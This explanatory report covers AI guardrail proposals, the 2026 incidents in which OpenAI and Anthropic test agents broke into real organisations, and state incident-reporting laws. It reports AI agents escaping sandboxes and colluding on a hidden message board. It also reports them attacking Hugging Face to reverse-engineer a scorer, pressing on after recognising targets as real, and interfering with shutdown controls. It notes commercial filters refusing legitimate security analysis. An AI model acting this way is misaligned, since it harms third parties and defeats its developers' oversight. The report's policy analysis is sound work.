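# Guardrails proposed after AI security incidents, and whether they change what companies do

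## What AI guardrails are and how a rule could change a company's behaviour

An AI guardrail is any safeguard meant to keep an AI system, or the company that develops it, from causing harm. The term covers technical controls, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious software, and legal duties, such as a deadline for telling a government about an accident. Pressure for legal duties grew in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during internal tests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, quickly demanded mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*.

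Guardrails also have drawbacks. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the organisations affected. He complained to the same reporters that the filters on commercial models block a lot of legitimate security work, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one.

### Frontier models and how companies test them

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually use thresholds based on computing power or money. California's SB 53, a transparency law from September 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before count as "large" and have heavier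 duties.

Many of these models now work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, defines an AI agent as a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It can create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. An agent with a command line and a network connection can carry out a bad idea by itself, whereas a chatbot needs a person to do it.

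Developers test agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to bring out a system's failures before others do. The sandbox matters most when testers want to know the worst a model can do, because they may switch off the filters that customers would encounter. They do this because they can learn little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses to hack. A clean result is only partial evidence that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access, and that results vary with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

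An unreleased model is one that its developer tests or uses internally but does not offer to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or start new training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and researchers' analyses, but they have no such sources for an internal one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. Outsiders may therefore know least about the most capable and least restricted models.

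### Protections before release, during operation and after harm

Proposed protections differ in when they act. Before release, a developer can test a model, submit to an audit or wait for a licence. Testers look for dangerous abilities. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation checks the developer's safety practices. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. Licensing is the strictest of the three, because a developer may not sell a model until an authority approves it, as with a new medicine. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 only invited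 developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, and its text expressly ruled out treating the invitation as a licensing requirement.

During operation, the main protections are monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. A simple monitor is a program that watches an agent's network traffic and cuts the connection when the agent contacts an address outside its sandbox. Sridhar Iyer of the networking company Versa told Kahn and Forlini that such controls must sit outside the model so that they work regardless of the instructions it has received. While California's legislature was considering SB 53, an Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. This technical capability differs from a shutdown power, which is a government's legal authority to order a developer to shut down, slow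 or restrict a system. Neither works on every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

Reporting, penalties and liability come after harm. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", as the statute defines it, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under liability, the developer pays the victim instead of the state. For example, a hospital whose records an AI agent had wiped could sue the developer for the cost of restoring them, though it might struggle to win. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across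 the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it and the people who use them.

This sorting is approximate, since a report about one accident may prevent the next. The July breaches happened during testing, so a duty that began only at a model's release would have begun too late.

### Four ways a rule can change practice

The simplest way a rule can change a company's behaviour is the threat of a penalty. A company that thinks only of money will comply if doing so costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs $100,000 on average, so the company saves money by ignoring any duty that costs more than that to obey. SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a smaller share for bigger companies. Fines for multiple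 violations can add up, and a lawsuit by a state costs a company more than the fine. Even so, a penalty of this size probably isn't enough without other pressures.

A rule can also get information from a company to people who can act on it. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat narrowing that gap as the central reason for compulsory reporting. A regulator who learns of similar sandbox failures at two companies can warn a third, and a customer who learns of one can switch to another company. But the recipient needs the staff and powers to use the information. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reports go to a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. Some state laws also restrict agencies from sharing what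 companies tell them about their internal use of models.

Damage to reputation may hurt more than a fine. After OpenAI's disclosure, Jake Williams, a researcher at the security firm IANS Research, asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again if the cause was a failure of its own controls. Reputation can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that when recruits tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those firms almost always take more interest in it. The claim deserves some scepticism because he is describing his own company's good influence. Disclosing an incident may also help a company's reputation, as Kahn and Forlini observe that admitting a model hacked a company on its own is also a boast about what the model can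 do.

Finally, a rule can remove a careless rival's advantage. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not, and this competition can lead every developer to take fewer precautions, which economists call a race to the bottom. If the same duty binds every competitor, a company may accept a precaution that it would never take alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues from this that the industry should not be left to police itself, because regulation shapes what the market rewards and Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive was proposing a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, also pointed to Anthropic's self-interest but drew nearly the opposite lesson, accusing the company of spreading fear to obtain complicated rules that younger firms could not meet. On either view, a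 great deal depends on which companies a rule covers, because one that leaves out foreign competitors leaves their advantage in place.

### Three ways a rule can fail

A rule does nothing about an event outside its scope, and a compute threshold can easily leave out capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026). On those figures, most of the year's Claude models fall below SB 53's threshold, however capable they are. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

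Other measures are also incomplete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

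Rules can also miss models that a company hasn't released. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, provided for enforcement only when a developer released a system externally. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use, but they don't define key trigger words such as "extensively", so a company has some room to decide for itself whether it has met the threshold.

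Even when a rule clearly applies, a company may comply only on paper, writing the policy and filing the summary on time without changing how it tests. Kwon and Casper note that both state laws require summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and that neither provides for independent verification. Under the European Union's rules, the developer decides which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. Internal systems can change continuously, so an honest quarterly summary may describe a system that no longer exists. A company can also meet a duty to red-team by hiring a small team, giving it two days and few tools, and truthfully reporting that it found nothing.

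A reporting rule fails most awkwardly when it leads a company to stop looking for problems it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena explain that if the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company gains by doing a weak one or none. Heavier fines for the faults a company discovers can give it even more reason not to look. Lawmakers can respond by requiring minimum tests, so that failing to run them is itself a breach. They can also let companies submit anonymised and aggregated reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a fault, but customers then cannot punish the company because they never learn its name. Lawmakers can also protect whistleblowers inside the company, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks.

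### A test for whether a rule changed practice

A rule changed practice only if the practice changed, someone outside the company can confirm it, and it would probably not have changed anyway.

The first condition is met only if people at the company now do something different, so a new policy document alone is not enough. To confirm such a change, an outsider such as an auditor needs access to internal records like the company's logs, because its blog posts can't confirm it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. The company planned to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

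The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the rule. Take safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and review it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Yet Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025, and SB 53 became law only in late September of that year. Some of the 12 may have acted because they expected legislation, and others would surely have published anyway. Usable evidence comes from the timing of a change, the reasons the company gave before the law existed, and the behaviour of similar companies the law doesn't cover.

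The test is strict and will miss some real effects, especially deterrence that leaves no trace. A rule that fails it may still have worked, but nobody has shown that it did.

Larkfield is an invented developer, subject to an invented law that requires companies to record every outside connection their agents make during tests and to report any escape from a sandbox within 72 hours. Before the law, Larkfield keeps no such records and has told nobody about two escapes. A year later, it announces that it records every connection. An auditor with access to its systems picks 200 test runs at random and finds complete records for 194 of them, so the practice has changed and an outsider has confirmed it. The auditor then learns that Larkfield's insurer had required the same records for cover four months before anyone introduced the bill. The record-keeping therefore fails the last condition, because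 Larkfield would probably have started it anyway.

Reporting is different, because the insurer never asked for it. Larkfield has since reported one escape within two days, the state agency holds the dated report, and the auditor finds no other escape in the records. A similar company in a state without the law had an escape and kept quiet until a newspaper found out. One company and one comparison are thin evidence, but they suggest the law probably changed what Larkfield reports but not what it records.

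## The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems

Hugging Face disclosed the best-known breach of 2026 before it knew whose models had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's live infrastructure over a weekend. The system had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Staff had found no sign that it had altered the public models and datasets on the company's site.

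Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. To reconstruct it, staff used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. They used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack code. The company informed law enforcement but could not say who was responsible. It suspected that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

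On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the attacker was a set of agents it had been testing, so both guesses were wrong. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The purpose of the test and the missing safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, known as a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide which safeguards a model will need. For this one, it had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers, the filters that stop its commercial models from carrying out high-risk cyber activity.

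OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes other missing protections. The agents ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's commercial models receive, without the automatic review of risky actions, and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The need to see a model's full hacking skill explains the missing classifiers but hardly the missing monitors, since monitors that only alert a person do not make the model any worse at hacking. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That figure may be generous, because OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

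### What the agents reached, and why

OpenAI's technical report, also from 26 August, describes a wider breach than Hugging Face's first notice did. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. In under 13 hours, they got from a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also used other people's accounts on other services. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services, plus a few that its models had accessed during other tests. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

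OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the test answers and had guessed that Hugging Face might have them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a somewhat different explanation. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days with about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

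Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set. They could already produce the right flag by a shortcut, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack could not have improved their results.

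The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board still quickly joined the attack once it was under way. OpenAI quotes a few that declined.

### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own models

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to link it to its own agents, and had missed warnings long before that. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were exchanging messages through a shared software server, and advised that the run could continue.

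Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked that server out. The next day OpenAI found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI then took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the response had not understood what the message board meant, and by 8 July the agents had built another and found a new route to the internet.

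On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. Agents attacking OpenAI's own network had triggered the alert, and OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. That was when the two companies first realised they were probably investigating the same event.

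OpenAI's statement of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" is thus accurate but flattering. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems by 16 July, and it helped OpenAI recognise its own part in the attack. The Decoder, using a Reuters timeline, counted at least a week between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI making the connection. The delay was almost eight weeks if counted from the observation in late May.

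### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and it published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July staff stopped all cyber tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. They began telling the affected organisations on 27 July. Two had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had still not reached the third when it published.

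These tests also measured hacking ability before release. A model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a machine to retrieve a flag. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. The models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet. They had kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models.

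Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious effect. Irregular had given its fictional target company the same name as a real website, and in four runs the model failed to reach the fictional company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

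Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but it stopped without being told to once it concluded that the company was real.

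Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developer intends. That view is defensible for Mythos 5 and the research model, which held a false belief for most of the run, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. Anthropic says Opus took the real company to be part of the exercise, but also reports that the model reasoned that way in only two of the four runs. Anthropic sees the newest model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but admits that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

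Anthropic points out that it found its incidents through a proactive review, whereas Hugging Face had detected OpenAI's. The review was quick, but it started about three months after the earliest break-in and only because a competitor had gone public. That disclosure changed what Anthropic did within two days, though probably no law had required it.

### Further cases in August and September

On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, again because the site shared a name with a fictional company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered this disclosure and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Meta later disclosed that one of its models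 had gained internet access through a testing error and exploited a weakness at another company.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and the Institute had done so on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the models. This slightly oversimplifies OpenAI's case, because its tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Staff there saw part of what was happening, and testing continued.

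On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

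### Why the autumn totals are not comparable

By late September, much larger numbers were being reported. The figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) refers to cases under investigation, some of them involving government websites. It cannot be used as a count of breaches, because it has no minimum level of harm and may include failed attempts and trivial events as well as break-ins.

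*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 5 October 2026) gives two smaller figures. OpenAI had disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. These were leaks of users' material, which an agent can cause without breaking into anything. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held 30 entries going back to 2022, including intrusions, deleted files and databases, unauthorised financial transactions and agents that interfered with the controls for shutting them down. Its compilers can list only the incidents they have heard about, so 30 is a minimum.

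The total depends on whether one counts incidents, test runs, agents or logged actions. Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident involving about 700 agents and more than 17,000 logged actions.

A count of incidents is usable only if it states what it includes, as METR's earlier list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, does. METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every individual incident that was described in enough detail, except tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 incidents found, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more of them because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour, not because its models misbehave more. If so, a rule that rewarded companies for low incident counts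 would mostly reward them for publishing less.

### What outsiders still lack

For the first month, outsiders had little information. Executives elsewhere in the industry pressed OpenAI for details, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. Arnold and Llerena collected the main questions that month: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the models had been told, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

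The August reports resolve the question about earlier incidents and part of the question about the agents' instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent's prompt restricted it to the specified weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents' shortcuts therefore violated explicit instructions. It remains unclear how far their training had encouraged them to obey requests from other agents. One researcher suggested this as an explanation, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue it.

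The strength of the sandbox is harder to judge. OpenAI had called it "highly isolated", but Jake Williams of IANS Research told Kahn and Forlini that this description was "either a cop out or a marketing strategy". The technical report partly supports both views. The agents had to exploit several previously unknown software flaws to get out, which suggests the barriers were real. But many test environments shared one credential for the software server, and the agents began leaving each other messages there without exploiting any flaw.

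No one independent of OpenAI checked this in the August investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the breach, the quality of its response, and the compromise of OpenAI's own network after 13 July. They could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI removed some details of how it trained that model.

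They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI has not fully explained why its staff let the run of 27 June continue, or why the observation in late May did not reach the people who handled the July outage. In August it was still reviewing how it responds to such signs. Anthropic withheld the names of its three victims and planned to release only one transcript at first, to protect them. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, and later committed to regularly publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. This may bring out some of the missing facts, because a subpoena can force a company to hand over records that it would leave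 out of a voluntary report.

### The first political demands

Within a day of OpenAI's admission, Greg Casar called for mandatory testing and disclosure, and for international cooperation. Connor Leahy of Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of superintelligent AI, told Kahn and Forlini that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, doubted that this incident would produce regulation by itself, but thought it would carry more weight because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials only months before.

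Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for new rules in its first response. By 30 July, both companies had briefed the European Commission and President Trump had told reporters "We're looking at controls", according to Harvey and Youssef in *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'*.

The experts Kahn and Forlini interviewed also disagreed about open-weight models, since Hugging Face had depended on a Chinese one for its defence. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support competitive open models, so that companies would not have to rely on Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open-weight models instead, and argued that those governments would then owe the public protection against cyberattacks.

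Casar's demand for testing does not fully address the July events, because the tests themselves caused the harm. A law requiring more hacking tests would mean more agents running with their filters off, so it would also need standards for containing and monitoring them. The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger, and the wiki posts support it better than the Hugging Face breach does. OpenAI published its role in the breach a day after recognising it, when Hugging Face already knew, but it said nothing publicly about the wiki posts until outsiders had found them.

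## Incident-reporting laws, tested on the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on reporting AI incidents by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but only California's was in force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), five days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

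### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires frontier developers to report incidents, and defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They differ mainly in who receives the report and how quickly. The table below compares the formal texts of SB 53 (California Legislature, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

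| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (some duties 2028) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
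| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable public authority | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Agency's first yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

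The penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to do so. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Each law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The agencies may share them with other parts of government, and must send the governor and legislators an anonymized, aggregated summary every year.

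### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define identically. The term covers:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
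4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

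The first three categories therefore apply only if somebody is hurt or property losses are enormous. If foreign spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was injured, SB 53 would not oblige the company to tell California. Amendments in 2025 narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a slightly wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that damages only property.

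Arnold and Llerena point out that a government is unlikely to need an incident report to learn of 50 deaths. Reports are most useful before any harm is done, and only the fourth category can apply that early.

### The breach under the fourth category

Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the known losses are far below $1 billion, so it was reportable only if it met every element of the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena checked it against those elements in July, when OpenAI had published little, and some of the information that came out in August changes the assessment.

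The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought they may have, since the agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information. But deception is hard to establish when it depends on what an AI agent intended. The agents may simply have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide it. The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues strengthens the case for deception, because it found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Studying a scorer to get a forbidden answer past it is fairly close to what most people mean by deceit. OpenAI could still argue that the agents described what they were doing in reasoning that the company could read.

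The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were being evaluated, but the test was meant to measure how well they could attack one program through one weakness in a controlled setting. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met because nothing suggested that OpenAI had designed the test to bring about a real attack on another company. The agents' prompts, which became known later, support this view because each restricted the agent to the specified weakness.

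The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering certain incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", but omits the law's qualifier about what the evaluation is designed to elicit. If regulators read the law that way, the fourth category would exclude every break-in that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, because they all happened during tests.

The last element, that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well enough, since the definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from the developer's control, but the scale does not. Arnold and Llerena stress that the financial harm was limited, that nobody was hurt, and that a long chain of further events separates this breach from one that injures dozens of people. They add that nearly every improvement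 in a model's capabilities increases the potential consequences of its actions, so such an increase cannot satisfy the element on its own.

The laws also don't specify the baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what people outside OpenAI believed in June, the breach surely raised the estimate of the danger, because the agents gained administrator-level access so quickly. There was no increase if the baseline is what the same models could already do the day before. The word "demonstrates" favours the first reading, but a company deciding whether to report would have good reason to prefer the second.

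A report is due only if all of these elements hold, so moderate doubts about each combine into a large doubt about whether one is required. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's lawyers put the chance of deception at 60 per cent, the chance that the test was not designed to elicit it at 80 per cent, and the chance of materially increased risk at 25 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that a report is due is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 12 per cent. Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting was arguably not required. California has since taken the same view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A court could disagree, but developers will probably treat the office's view as guidance because it receives the reports.

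Arnold and Llerena's deeper complaint is that a company can't tell whether these laws require it to report an incident until it has most of the information the reporting duty is supposed to produce. Someone has to investigate first to know whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether the incident shows a greater risk to the public.

### What a report would have added

Even if the breach had qualified, California would have learned very little from a report. OpenAI could have met the requirement by giving the date, the reason the incident qualified and a short plain statement, and it voluntarily published more than that on 21 July. SB 53 allows a company to amend its report if it learns more later, but does not require it to.

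Arnold and Llerena list questions that a better report would answer, including how long the company took to detect and then contain the breach, how quickly it alerted those affected, and how and when it plans to restart testing. An answer to the last question would have been useful in early July, when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests and the agents soon found a new route to the internet.

The deadlines made no difference to the breach itself. OpenAI recognised its part on 20 July and went public two weeks before California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. A deadline could have made a difference if it had applied to the earlier warning signs. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its software server on 5 July. If it had been required to report this within 72 hours, the limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents started running commands at Hugging Face. A 15-day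 limit would have expired on 20 July, after the damage was done. A short deadline is of little use unless the law's definition of an incident includes such events, and an early report would have prevented nothing unless somebody at the agency understood it and acted.

None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into. Hugging Face's experience is probably the best argument for such a duty. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the breach "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. The company detected the intrusion itself but had to guess its source, and guessed wrong. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. A confidential report to a state agency would help such victims only if the agency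 warned them.

### Wider reporting, more detail and better use of the information

Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for reporting. They think theft of a model and loss of control should be reportable even when nobody is harmed, but that a report should not require either loss of control or deception. They would instead require a report when the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, evidence of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety or security measures. The Hugging Face breach easily meets this test, and the server takeover of 5 July probably does too. However, the test is vaguer than the present one, and a company may honestly misjudge what a regulator would find surprising.

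They also want governments to see more of what happens with unreleased models. Existing incident-reporting laws are better here than their critics sometimes suggest, because the definition of a frontier model does not depend on release and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Being unreleased therefore did not in itself put OpenAI's research model outside the law. Governments learn much less about internal models under these laws when nothing has gone badly wrong.

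Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators a narrow power to keep the rules current by refining what companies must report and dropping types of event once they are well understood. New York already has a similar power, because the State Senate authorised the new office to write rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including information from after an incident. The office could probably use this power to demand the missing details, but it is less clear that it could require reports of events outside the statutory definition. California's emergency office has no comparable power, because SB 53 only lets it write regulations that designate federal rules a company can follow instead of the state's.

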